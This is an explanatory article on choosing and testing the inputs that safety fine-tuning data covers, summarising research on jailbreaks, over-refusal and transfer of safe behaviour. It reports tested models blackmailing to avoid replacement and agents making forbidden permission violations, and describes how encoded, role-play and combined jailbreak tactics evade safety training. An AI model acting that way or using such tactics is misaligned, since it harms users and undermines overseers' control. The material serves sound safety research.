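# Choosing which inputs safety fine-tuning data must cover

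## What safety fine-tuning data does and why it leaves gaps

Safety fine-tuning trains a language model to avoid harmful answers and actions. It follows pretraining, the first stage of training, which gives the model its knowledge and skills. It uses chosen examples of requests to decline, requests to answer, and risky situations handled well. No set of examples can include every topic, wording, language, software tool and assigned character that will come up once the model is in use, so the people who build the set rely on safe behavior carrying over to inputs outside it.

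Coverage is the extent to which the safety data includes examples of the kinds of input the model will receive. Transfer occurs when training on those examples makes the model behave safely on kinds of input the data doesn't include. Gaps remain for kinds of input that the data doesn't include and that safe behavior doesn't transfer to.

### From pretraining to a model that declines

In pretraining, developers train a neural network on a vast amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. NVIDIA trained the small open model described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) on 25 trillion tokens from web pages, code, mathematics and nineteen languages besides English. A pretrained model continues text plausibly but does not consistently refuse any kind of request. If a dangerous question is phrased in a way that usually precedes an answer, the model will tend to answer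 it.

Safety examples then enter in up to three forms. Suppose a user asks how to read a partner's private messages in secret. In supervised fine-tuning, the training example holds that request together with a finished response, perhaps one that declines and offers help with raising the worry openly. Training makes that response more probable. For a request x and a response made of tokens y1 to yn, it minimizes

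−[log π(y1 | x) + log π(y2 | x, y1) + … + log π(yn | x, y1, …, yn−1)]

where π is the probability that the model assigns to each token, given everything before it. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse too much, averages this loss over ordinary and safety examples pooled together. Nothing in the formula marks an example as a safety example, so the whole lesson lies in the responses the builder supplies. They need not all be refusals. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA assigned each prompt a response mode: offer a helpline, refuse with a brief explanation, or answer the harmless part of the request and ignore the rest.

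Preference optimization uses pairs of responses to the same request, with one response in each pair marked as better. For the request about the partner's messages, the chosen response declines and the rejected one gives instructions. For a harmless request to recover one's own messages from an old phone, the chosen response helps and the rejected one refuses. NVIDIA built both kinds of pairs for *Nemotron 3 Nano* and used them to train a reward model, a separate model that scores responses during later training. The common alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

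Reinforcement learning needs only the request and a way to score whatever the model writes. The model produces its own answers to the question about the partner's messages, a judge (usually another language model) labels each one, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents an open model with 501 billion parameters, gives a short scoring rule. A response passes if it answers a harmless request, or if it refuses a harmful one or steers the conversation elsewhere. The judge also receives context that the response alone would not reveal, such as the intent behind a disguised request or the unsafe action in a task with tools.

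### The training set as a mixture

Whatever form the examples take, the builder ends up with several kinds of input in chosen amounts:

D = w1·D1 + w2·D2 + … + wk·Dk

Each Di is a distribution over one kind of input, such as one-question chats in English or long tasks with tools. The weights wi are zero or positive and add up to one. To draw a training example, the builder picks kind i with probability wi and then picks an example from Di. The builder decides which Di to include and what weight to give each, and leaving a kind out is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

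*DataFlex* (2026), a framework for selecting and mixing training data, formulates data weighting as finding the weights that give the trained model the lowest loss on a validation set. This is a problem for safety work because that loss doesn't reflect how badly the model handles a kind of input missing from both the training and validation sets.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a published example of the weights. It lists the prompts that the Allen Institute for AI used for its open reasoning models. The 7-billion-parameter version had 2,268,468 supervised prompts, of which 42% were mathematics and science, 30% code, 20% chat and instruction following, and 4% safety (89,642 prompts). In the DPO stage, 11,881 of the 200,000 prompts, about 6%, were for safety. The safety portion combines three public datasets, whose names don't show how many prompts involve a tool,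 a second language or an assigned persona, so a useful list of Di needs finer categories than dataset names.

### Two measures that need each other

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers unsafely; lower is better. Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

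A test might have ten prompts, five harmful and five benign pairs, which are harmless prompts with the same form as the harmful ones. For example, the question about one's own old phone is the benign pair of the question about a partner's messages. Four imaginary models might score as follows.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Attack success rate | Over-refusal rate |
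|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0% | 100% |
| Answers everything | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 100% | 0% |
| Refuses at alarming words | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 20% | 60% |
| Mostly responds to meaning | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 20% | 0% |

The model that refuses everything ranks first on attack success rate alone, but it is useless. The last two models tie at 20%, although one is plainly better.

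The same trade-off appears in real systems. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compares fixed reminders given to a model. A reminder about safety lowered attack success to 30.45%, with over-refusal at 85.24%. With a reminder about helpfulness, attack success was 68.22% and over-refusal was 59.95%. Choosing between them requires deciding how bad each kind of error is. The rates are high because the test used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safety training) that had already worked and harmless prompts that the model had already refused. With no reminder, the same model refused no general harmless requests, so an over-refusal rate is hard to interpret without a description of the harmless prompts used to measure it.

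Training also affects how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones. Reflection's reinforcement-learning data held five harmful requests for every harmless one. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the reinforcement-learning stage raised the model's refusal of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms and cut its compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. A later stage merged this safety-trained model with one trained for coding and reasoning, which lowered refusal of harmful requests by 4.4% and raised compliance with harmless ones by 9.9%. The released model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones.

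Attacks succeed when refusal generalizes too little from the training data, and over-refusal occurs when it generalizes too much. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to harmless cues in harmful training prompts, which the model learns to treat as triggers for refusal. Words such as "inject", "drop" and "execute" appear in some harmful requests but are routine in database work. Adding 248 harmless examples built around such triggers led to less over-refusal than adding about 22,000 general ones. The list of Di therefore needs harmless kinds of input as well as harmful ones, and a large amount of ordinary chat data is not a substitute for the harmless kinds.

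### Why gaps appear

A small amount of safety data can make a model much safer. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites a 2023 study by Bianchi and colleagues for the rule of thumb that making refusals about 5% of the training examples is often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. The result depends heavily on how closely those prompts resemble the training examples. Safe behavior clearly transfers to prompts outside the training data, but the limits of that transfer need explaining.

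*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced the best-known explanation for these gaps, called mismatched generalization. Pretraining uses a larger and more diverse set of text than safety training, so a model acquires abilities that its safety training never covered. When an input relies on one of those abilities, the model can respond competently but without the safety behavior it was trained to show.

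Their clearest case was harmful requests written in a text encoding. The 32 requests came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming, organized attempts to provoke bad behavior before release. OpenAI's GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 3% of the plain requests but 34% of the encoded ones, because it was capable enough to follow the encoding. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed at 3% only because it could not follow the encoding. The researchers classed 91% of its responses to the encoded requests as neither an answer nor a refusal.

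If this account is right, adding examples of one kind closes the gap for that kind but gives little reason to expect improvement on other kinds. Wei and colleagues found an example in Anthropic's Claude v1.3, which had apparently been trained against harmful role-play and refused every role-play attack they tried. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one other method succeeded. The model also refused a harmless control question in the role-play wording, so the training seems to have also caused over-refusal.

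The account also predicts that scale alone will not close the gap, because safety training must cover each new ability a model gains. Reflection has since run something close to a test of this on early versions of Beam. As the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes, its researchers enlarged the safety-trained model from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters and kept the data and recipe fixed. Over-refusal of harmless requests fell by 48.7% in relative terms, but the rate of correct responses to harmful requests also fell, by 3.1%.

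Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training data of the models they attacked, so they inferred the mismatch from the models' behavior. They also described a separate failure, competing objectives, in which a prompt makes the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse. They attributed this failure to the training objective and did not expect more data or larger models to fix it, so a successful attack does not always mean that a Di is missing.

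Mismatched generalization doesn't explain what a model will do by default when no user is asking for anything harmful. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in agentic misalignment tests, which are simulated workplace tasks where a tool-using model could reach its goal, or avoid replacement, by harmful means. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety data, which consisted overwhelmingly of chats without tools, rather than safety training that accidentally rewarded such behavior or spillover from training on other skills. They hypothesize that where coverage is insufficient, the model "tends to revert to the pretraining prior", meaning the behavior that pretraining text made likely. A test scenario that resembles the opening of a dramatic story would then lead the model to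 act like the AIs in such stories.

Several results support the hypothesis that a model falls back on expectations from pretraining where its safety training doesn't apply. Harmful behavior was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if the safety training had become tied to the Claude character. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced harmful behavior with no change to the later fine-tuning data. Harmful behavior also kept falling during reinforcement learning, even in a baseline model, which is evidence against accidental rewards and spillover as the cause. Together, these results are good evidence that pretraining expectations matter in these tests, but the evidence is weaker for other kinds of input, and the researchers present the fallback as a hypothesis.

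On this account, builders can change what the model falls back on as well as add examples of the uncovered kind. Both should help, but changing the fallback could improve behavior on many uncovered kinds at once, including some that nobody thought to list. Kutasov and colleagues report evidence consistent with this. Training on scenarios modeled on the tests lowered misalignment rates on those tests but not on a broader held-out audit, whereas training on a small set of conversations that taught the principles behind good conduct lowered both.

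*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) gives the idea indirect support. Models with safety material included in pretraining kept most of their safe behavior through later fine-tuning, and kept it better than models that received safety training only afterwards, though they lost some general usefulness. The support is indirect because the finding is about durability, and a model that keeps its safe behavior through further training can still fail on a kind of input it has never seen.

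*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether gaps follow the data, because it compares models prompt by prompt. On 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a jailbreak dataset, the vulnerabilities of models from different training runs with the same safety data correlated at 0.854. The correlation fell to 0.390 for models from the same run with different safety data. On 1,212 jailbreaks written by people, changing the safety data made no such difference, and the corresponding correlations were 0.773 and 0.821. The removed safety data included WildJailbreak's own training examples. Removing one kind of example therefore changed which prompts of that kind broke the models but left the pattern elsewhere mostly intact, which is consistent with the local picture of Wei and colleagues. The test covers only one recipe and one replacement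 dataset.

For the builder, the disagreement between the accounts comes down to how two models compare on each kind of input, one trained with wi at zero and the other with wi above zero. The comparison measures attack success and over-refusal on Di. If the models behave alike, transfer from other training data is enough, and examples of another kind would be more useful. If they differ, the kind needs its own examples or training that changes what the model falls back on. Nobody can run this comparison for every conceivable Di, so builders need a general way to tell when transfer suffices and when a kind of input must have its own examples.

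## Listing the kinds of input and testing which need their own data

Before testing transfer, a builder needs a list of the kinds of input the model will receive. Inputs vary along several dimensions, and a workable list uses six. Each Di in the mixture takes one value on every dimension.

| Dimension | Example values | Where builders find the values |
|---|---|---|
| Harm topic | Fraud, self-harm, weapons | Usage policies, harm taxonomies |
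| Wording and format | Direct question, slang, text encoding | Red-teaming |
| Language | English, Portuguese, Yoruba | Usage data, launch plans |
| Tools and system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) | No tools, access to email | Product plans |
| Conversation length | One question, twenty turns | Usage data, product plans |
| Persona | Default assistant, tutor, fictional character | Product plans, red-teaming |

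Harm topics have the most published lists. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of red-teaming research, groups these lists by starting point: developers' usage policies, types of harm, the people at risk, professional domains, or everyday scenarios. One list takes 11 categories from the uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. Another divides five broad areas into 61 specific harms. The survey warns that lists based on types of harm often overlap and leave things out.

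They also go out of date. *ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a tool that generates safety tests, cites a dataset in which only one of 839 drug-related entries mentions fentanyl, the leading cause of drug deaths. A builder who checked only the category totals would think drugs were well covered.

Usage data corrects some of this, but mostly for ordinary requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares AdvBench and HarmBench, two common sets of harmful prompts, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On average, the benchmark prompts were more similar to each other (0.19) than to the real queries (0.055). Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so nobody can say how closely the benchmarks match real attacks. For now, the kinds of attack on the list have to come from red-teaming.

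### Measuring what a dataset already covers

With the list in hand, a builder can count how existing data fills it. Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *TRIDENT*, did this for six public datasets, looking at vocabulary, harmful intent and jailbreak tactics. When they sorted the prompts into 14 standard hazard categories, most fell under violent crime, non-violent crime and sexual content. They then used a language model to sort the prompts into 100 finer categories and computed the entropy

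H = −Σ pi log2 pi

where pi is the share of prompts in category i. The maximum is 6.64, when all 100 categories are equally full. The six datasets scored from 5.08 to 5.56, and the researchers' own, which they built for diversity, scored 6.21. Raising 2 to the power H gives the equivalent number of equally full categories, about 34 to 47 for the existing datasets and 74 for the new one.

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had a 20% lower attack success rate when fine-tuned on a version of the new dataset with jailbreak tactics added than when fine-tuned on the best of the six. Entropy is still an imperfect target, because it is highest when every category has the same number of examples, and categories that other training already protects need fewer.

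Counting labels also gives credit for near-duplicates. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage inside the model. The method records the model's internal activations on a small set of harmful prompts, finds the main directions along which those activations vary, and scores new prompts by their position along these directions, both singly and in combination. Adding redundant or harmless prompts raised these scores only slightly, but it did raise older measures based on individual neurons. The researchers designed the method for test sets, though a builder could apply it to training data. The results depend on the initial prompts, since a harm missing from them may not get its own direction.

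A total for a whole dataset can hide a category that has no data. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) recommends reporting the size, origin and verification of the data for each language, and *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports diversity for each language. The first paper also advises against counting single-question data as coverage of longer conversations.

No dataset can cover every combination of input types. With 14 harm categories, 10 request styles and 12 languages, there are 1,680 combinations. Two tool settings, three conversation lengths and four personas multiply that by 24, to 40,320. Ten examples of each would come to 403,200, more than four times the number of safety prompts in the supervised data for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. For most combinations, the builder will have to rely on transfer from examples of other combinations, and needs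 to find the ones where transfer won't work.

### The hold-out test

The hold-out test measures what happens when the safety data lacks one value of one dimension, such as Portuguese or tasks with an email tool.

1. Fix the total number of safety examples, say 10,000, and set aside test prompts of the kind in question.
2. Fine-tune a model on every listed kind except that one.
3. Fine-tune the same starting model again with the kind included, removing examples of the other kinds in proportion so that the total stays at 10,000.
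4. Repeat both runs with several random seeds.
5. Give every model the same harmful test prompts and benign pairs, and compare attack success and over-refusal.

Equal totals matter because extra safety data of any kind might help, and the builder wants to know whether this kind does. The shared starting model and repeated seeds reduce the risk of mistaking chance variation for an effect of the data. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* estimates how much each source of variation contributed to differences in failure rates among 150 small models. The pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance, the particular pretraining run for 32%, and the random order of the later training examples for 19%. The intervals around these estimates are wide, but the estimates are still good reason not to trust a comparison based on one run of each kind, or on two runs from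 different base models.

A further run with no safety data gives the comparison a scale. If attack success on the kind is a0 with no safety data, a1 with the kind left out and a2 with it included, the share of the benefit that transfers is

(a0 − a1) / (a0 − a2)

A value near 1 means that training data for the other kinds of input already provides most of the protection. The table below applies this to a builder with three kinds of input. All the numbers are invented attack success rates.

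| Safety data | Test: English chat | Test: Portuguese chat | Test: email tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 62% | 55% |
| All three kinds | 4% | 5% | 7% |
| All but Portuguese chat | 4% | 7% | 7% |
| All but email tasks | 3% | 5% | 41% |

For Portuguese, the share is (62 − 7) / (62 − 5), or 96%. For email tasks, it is (55 − 41) / (55 − 7), or 29%. The builder should add email examples next, as long as the model doesn't reach 7% by refusing ordinary email work. If the email examples raised over-refusal on the benign pairs from 8% to 10%, they would still be worth including, but if they raised it to 50%, they would need to be rewritten first.

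Published tests often leave out the comparison run in which the training data includes the kind of input being tested. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) trained two agents on one type of task and tested them on another type that was new to both. The agent with safety training made profitable violations of restricted permissions in 27.4% of 62 runs, compared with 45.2% for the agent without it. It also did more useful work when it had wider permission, so general caution doesn't explain the lower rate. If the runs are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the improvement is about 1 to 34 percentage points. On the type of task used in training, the agent with safety training made no such violations in 48 attempts. The two types may differ in difficulty, but the contrast suggests that transfer was partial and that adding some examples of the second type would help.

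*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) found much stronger transfer between tools. Its method used 55 file-system tasks and lowered attack success on eight other tool domains from 41.0–63.4% for unmodified agents to 0–6.8%. The defenses it compared included stores of past safety experience as well as further training, so the result is only indirect evidence about fine-tuning data.

Training on one kind of input can also make a model worse on another, which is a reason to test every combination. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports on training Google's Gemma-3-27B-IT to respond to manipulated prompts as it would to clean ones. Training against jailbreaks cut a measure of sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken suggestion) from 1.00 to 0.42. Training the model to stay calm after repeated rejection worked, but it raised jailbreak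 success from 49% to 87%. The researchers think the model learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a harmful request. Jailbreak training left jailbreak success almost unchanged, at 51%, so a model also needs testing on the kind of input it was trained on. These results come from a single model, and the training method varied between the kinds of training compared.

### How many test prompts

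If a model fails on a proportion p of the prompts of some kind, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the largest failure rate still compatible with seeing no failures, at 95% confidence. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, this bound is close to 3/n. A bound of 1% therefore requires about 300 trials with no failures (299 exactly), and a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

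Establishing a 1% bound on the failure rate for each of the 1,680 combinations takes 300 harmful prompts per combination, or 504,000 in total. A hold-out comparison with three seeds on each side uses six models, so it requires about three million responses, not counting those for benign pairs. Even then, if every combination had a true failure rate of exactly 1%, about 84 of them would show no failures by chance.

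Comparing two models' failure rates takes more prompts than bounding one model's rate. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,679 prompts per model. In the invented table, 300 prompts per cell would leave the 2-point Portuguese difference uncertain by nearly 4 points either way, but the 34-point email difference would be clear. Small hold-out tests are therefore good for finding large gaps, which a builder should fix first.

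The trials also have to be independent, and prompts from the same template are not. The usual correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per family and ρ is the correlation of results within a family. With ten paraphrases per family and a correlation of 0.1, 300 prompts give about as much information as 158 independent ones. Some popular test sets are highly repetitive. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that over 45% of AdvBench's prompts were near-identical at a strict similarity threshold. At a looser threshold, about 11% were unique, against nearly 94% for a comparison set of school mathematics problems.

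Skilled red-teaming can provide the same evidence with less testing. In Kaur's example, a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failure to break a model is then as strong evidence of safety as a clean result on roughly 4,400 fixed prompts for a harm with a rate of 0.1%. However, the hundred probes in a campaign count as one trial because each depends on the last. Estimating the 90% figure requires a model known to be unsafe, which the hold-out test supplies when transfer is poor.

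However many prompts the test uses, the bound on failures applies to real users only if the test prompts resemble what those users send.

### How the test misleads

Leakage from training data into test data makes transfer look better than it is. If a builder translates the English training prompts into Portuguese and uses the translations as the test, the model may score well only because it recognizes the same requests. Builders can prevent this by assigning each original request to training or testing before they paraphrase, translate or disguise it. *Not Safe for All* (2026), which studies safety filters for image generators, kept every request and its five dialect paraphrases on the same side of the split. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) did the same with families of questions that share a core idea.

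A search for copied text is useful as a second check but weak on its own. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026) found no duplicates between its 250 AdvBench training requests and HarmBench, but it did find related intents, so it didn't claim the two were fully independent. *ToolSafe* (2026) instead compared the meaning of each test item with that of its nearest neighbors in the training set. For wording, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) recommends a stricter split, in which no family of attacks appears in both the training and test sets.

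Safety judges also make mistakes. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), a search for refusal phrases and an automatic safety classifier disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 responses. In most of these, the model had given a harmless answer without a standard refusal phrase, so the phrase search would have overstated the failures. Fine-tuning can also make a model write incoherent text, and *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) shows that safety verdicts on such text are unreliable.

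Small judging errors matter at this scale. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers will report about three failures in 300 answers from a perfectly safe model. If a judge catches only 80% of real failures and reports none on 300 prompts, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to 1.25%. Canale advises checking the judge against human grades on a sample of responses. Human graders also disagree with each other. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, two researchers who labeled 1,200 responses reached an agreement score of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

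Sampling only one response per prompt adds more noise. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) drew 20 responses to each prompt from Llama 3.1 8B. One response matched the majority verdict 92.5% of the time, and using three raised this to 95%. More responses make the result for each prompt more reliable, but they don't count as additional independent prompts in the 3/n bound.

Finally, the test needs benign pairs, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would seem to show transfer. To pass Canale's protocol, a model must stay within set limits on harmful answers, over-refusal and lost capability.

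### Failures that appear only in combination

A model can handle two kinds of input separately and fail when they are combined. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on 70 prompts from seven harm categories. One familiar jailbreak technique succeeded 14.3% of the time alone and 71.4% when they combined it with a second. Adding a third made no difference. Other pairs of the same three techniques succeeded 28.6% and 42.9% of the time, so the effect depends on which techniques are combined.

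The evidence is thin because the breakdown gives a rate for only one of the three techniques used alone, and the two headline rates correspond to one and five of the seven harm categories. The researchers suggest that combined demands overload the model's reasoning about safety, but they did not measure this. Still, the result fits mismatched generalization, since safety data that covers each technique separately may include few examples of them together.

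Ugarte and colleagues suggest a method from software testing that covers every pair of values without covering every full combination. The example with 14 topics, 12 languages and 10 styles contains 140 + 168 + 120 = 428 pairs, and 168 combinations are enough to include them all. One such set numbers the styles from 0 to 9 and assigns each pairing of topic i with language j the style equal to the remainder when i + j is divided by 10. At 300 prompts per combination, the test needs 50,400 prompts instead of 504,000. A first screen with 30 prompts per combination needs only 5,040, and it puts an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate of any combination that shows no failures.

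Pair testing can miss a failure that requires three particular values, and a bad score doesn't show which pair caused it. The builder can find the pair by changing one value at a time and checking which changes stop the failures.

The builder then runs the hold-out test on the pair. One training set includes Portuguese chats and English email tasks but no Portuguese email tasks. The other is the same size and includes all three. If models trained on the two sets fail equally often on Portuguese email tasks, the builder can leave that combination out.

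## Harm topics, wording and format

Published experiments suggest that safe behavior transfers more easily between harm topics than between wordings or formats. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests on one topic will often refuse them on others, but it may comply with a familiar request in an unfamiliar wording or format. Wording here means the phrasing of a request, including any jailbreak tactic that disguises it. Format means the kind of task the user sets, such as a question, an instruction or an image to mark up.

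### Transfer between harm topics

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, trained separate models on different harm topics and tested each one on all of them. They used DPO on 1,500 pairs about physical harm, 1,500 about toxicity (insults, manipulation and discrimination), 1,500 general safety pairs, or 787 pairs about cybercrime, which were all they had. The test prompts included a jailbreak that tells the model to avoid the usual phrases of refusal. These are the attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over three training runs:

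| Test topic | Before training | General data | Cybercrime data | Physical-harm data | Toxicity data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 37.3% | 7.1% | 17.3% | 8.0% | 9.3% |
| Cybercrime | 61.2% | 24.9% | 42.3% | 24.9% | 35.8% |
| Physical harm | 40.0% | 14.7% | 21.8% | 15.6% | 16.0% |
| Toxicity | 13.3% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 3.1% |

Toxicity data protected against physical-harm requests almost as well as physical-harm data did. On cybercrime, general data and physical-harm data both worked much better than cybercrime data. The same unexpected pattern appeared in Qwen2.5 14B. Cybercrime data left attack success on cybercrime nearly unchanged (37.3% before, 38.3% after), while physical-harm and toxicity data each lowered it to 28.4%.

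Cybercrime examples may still be useful. The cybercrime set was about half the size of the others, and in a separate test on a smaller Qwen model, attack success fell from 24.0% with 1,000 pairs to 12.8% with 2,000. The training and test sets also defined the topic differently. Every training pair was labeled as a privacy violation as well as cybercrime, whereas the test prompts were about breaking into computer systems. The test had only 67 cybercrime prompts, so differences of a few percentage points are weak evidence.

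The starting models had also already been through safety training. The new pairs may have strengthened existing refusals on every topic, which would make transfer look easier than it is for a model fresh from pretraining. Wu and colleagues found weaker transfer when they fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 8B model that was initially much less safe. They compared data from two of their 14 harm categories with data from all 14, keeping prompt length similar. Both datasets made the model safer overall. Compared with the full dataset, the two-category data gave somewhat better results on its own categories and worse results on the other 12.

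Harmful answers on different topics may depend on the same parts of a model, which is one reason to expect some transfer between topics. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a mechanism shared across harm types. The researchers used harmful prompts from one category to select model weights, removed those weights, and tested the model on a different category, after checking by hand that the two sets didn't overlap. If safety training acts on a shared mechanism, examples of one harm can reduce others. But the researchers removed weights, and safety training might change a model in some other way.

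Apparent transfer between topics can also be over-refusal. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), refusal training on harmful political prompts alone cut unsafe behavior on broader safety tests from 26.3% to 0.1%. But the same model refused 74% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a set designed to resemble harmful requests, up from 2%. Adding harmless examples near the boundary between harmless and harmful requests to the training data lowered refusal of harmless requests from 32.9% to 4.2% on a held-out set of political prompts, while refusal of harmful ones fell from 91.9% to 87.7%.

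Guan and colleagues report only attack success for their topic comparison, but their main experiment, with 5,406 pairs, gives some idea of the risk of over-refusal. The over-refusal rate fell slightly in Llama 3.1 8B, from 10.8% to 8.8%, but rose from 47.6% to 69.2% in the smallest Qwen model. Blanket refusal is therefore unlikely to explain the Llama results in the table.

Released models are still safer on some topics than on others. *aiXamine* (2026) evaluated such models and found an average gap of 16.8 points between a model's best and worst categories in its safety tests. xAI's Grok 3 scored above 90 in two categories of one test and below 70 in three others. The paper compares this unevenness to overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too narrowly. That is plausible, but the evaluation was done without access to training data, and some categories may have harder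 prompts.

### Questions, instructions and pictures

The early evidence on format comes from Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues' *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023). They took 2,000 questions from Anthropic's red-teaming data, had GPT-3.5 Turbo write safe responses, and added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 general ones. They fine-tuned two LLaMA models and one Falcon model, and the results were similar across all three. A few hundred safety examples made the models much safer, but the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on all 2,000 mishandled more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones.

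The researchers also rewrote each question as an instruction. "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house. They trained models on the questions, the instructions, or an equal mixture of both. A separate model, trained on human ratings of harmfulness, scored the responses.

Models trained on safety examples phrased as questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on safety examples phrased as instructions. Models trained on a mixture of the two also gave relatively safe responses, so phrasing half the safety examples as instructions was enough to get most of the benefit. A likely reason is that the 20,000 general examples, which were largely instructions with helpful answers, taught the model to comply with instructions, and the safety questions did little to counteract this.

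Even the model without safety data tended to disagree when asked whether it believed a hateful claim, but it would write an argument for the same claim when instructed to. A builder who tests only with opinion questions would miss this failure. Bianchi and colleagues made many of their test prompts by adding standard phrases to existing text, so the experiment covers a narrow range of questions and instructions. It also includes no jailbreaks.

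Vision-language models show a similar gap. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary questions about an image with grounding, in which the model marks the part of the image that a request describes. On a social bias test before safety fine-tuning, one model refused only about 10% of harmful grounding requests and another refused almost none. Refusal was low in every bias category, which suggests that the problem was the format. After fine-tuning, both models refused more than 90% of the requests in most categories.

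### Plain and adversarial requests

The largest published comparison of wordings used WildJailbreak, a dataset that Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *WildTeaming at Scale*. It contains four kinds of prompt: plain harmful requests, plain harmless ones that resemble them, and adversarial versions of both. They made the adversarial prompts by combining two to seven jailbreak tactics found in real chatbot conversations. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples plus different parts of the dataset, with 50,000 examples of each kind in the full version.

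| Safety data added | Plain harmful: attack success | Adversarial harmful: attack success | Plain harmless: refused | Adversarial harmless: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
| Plain only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Adversarial only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Harmful only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 10.0% | 54.4% |

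By the transfer formula for the hold-out test, plain examples provided about 19% of the available protection against adversarial requests, while adversarial examples provided about 68% of the available protection against plain requests. These shares are approximate because the full mixture probably contained twice as many safety examples as either half. But a difference in size can't explain why transfer was so much stronger from adversarial examples to plain requests than the reverse.

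Training on harmless examples mainly reduced refusals of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak. Without these examples, the model refused over half of such prompts, while its refusal rate on plain harmless prompts barely changed. It had apparently learned to refuse because of the style itself. No run left out only the adversarial harmless examples, so the experiment doesn't show whether plain harmless examples would have been enough.

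Adding harmless examples also improved resistance to jailbreaks from another source. On a set of templates written by people, attack success was 36.7% after training on harmful examples alone and 14.0% after training on all four kinds. Learning to refuse a familiar style doesn't help against jailbreaks in a different style. Training on pairs of prompts with the same style but different intent may push the model to respond to the request itself.

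Wu and colleagues measured how much varied wording helps when the dataset size is fixed at 3,000 examples. They made two less varied versions of their dataset, one by rewriting prompts in simpler words and the other by selecting prompts that resembled each other. Averaged over seven tests, attack success was 27% before safety training, 19% after training on either less varied version and 12% after training on the original. Selecting similar prompts may also have narrowed the range of topics, but rewriting kept the prompts' harmful intent and attack success was just as high.

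The same researchers compared training on requests disguised by one jailbreak method with training on the same requests disguised by a mixture of six. Average attack success across seven tests was 37% before training, 24% after training on past-tense rewriting alone, 20% with a method that combines paraphrase and misspelling, and 10% with the mixture. The past-tense data didn't help on harmful requests adapted to a persona, where attack success was 44% before training and 49% after. The mixture lowered it to 9%, but it included persona prompts, so that result reflects coverage as well as transfer.

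New wordings can still succeed after several rounds of training. In *SEAS*, Diao, Li and colleagues (2024) alternately trained an attacking model and a target model, using a dataset with five harm topics and nine attack styles. Each round added 2,000 pairs of safe and unsafe responses to the target's training. Over three rounds, attack success fell from 62.2% to 7.0% on their own test, and from 24.9% to 5.1% and 20.4% to 2.5% on two outside datasets.

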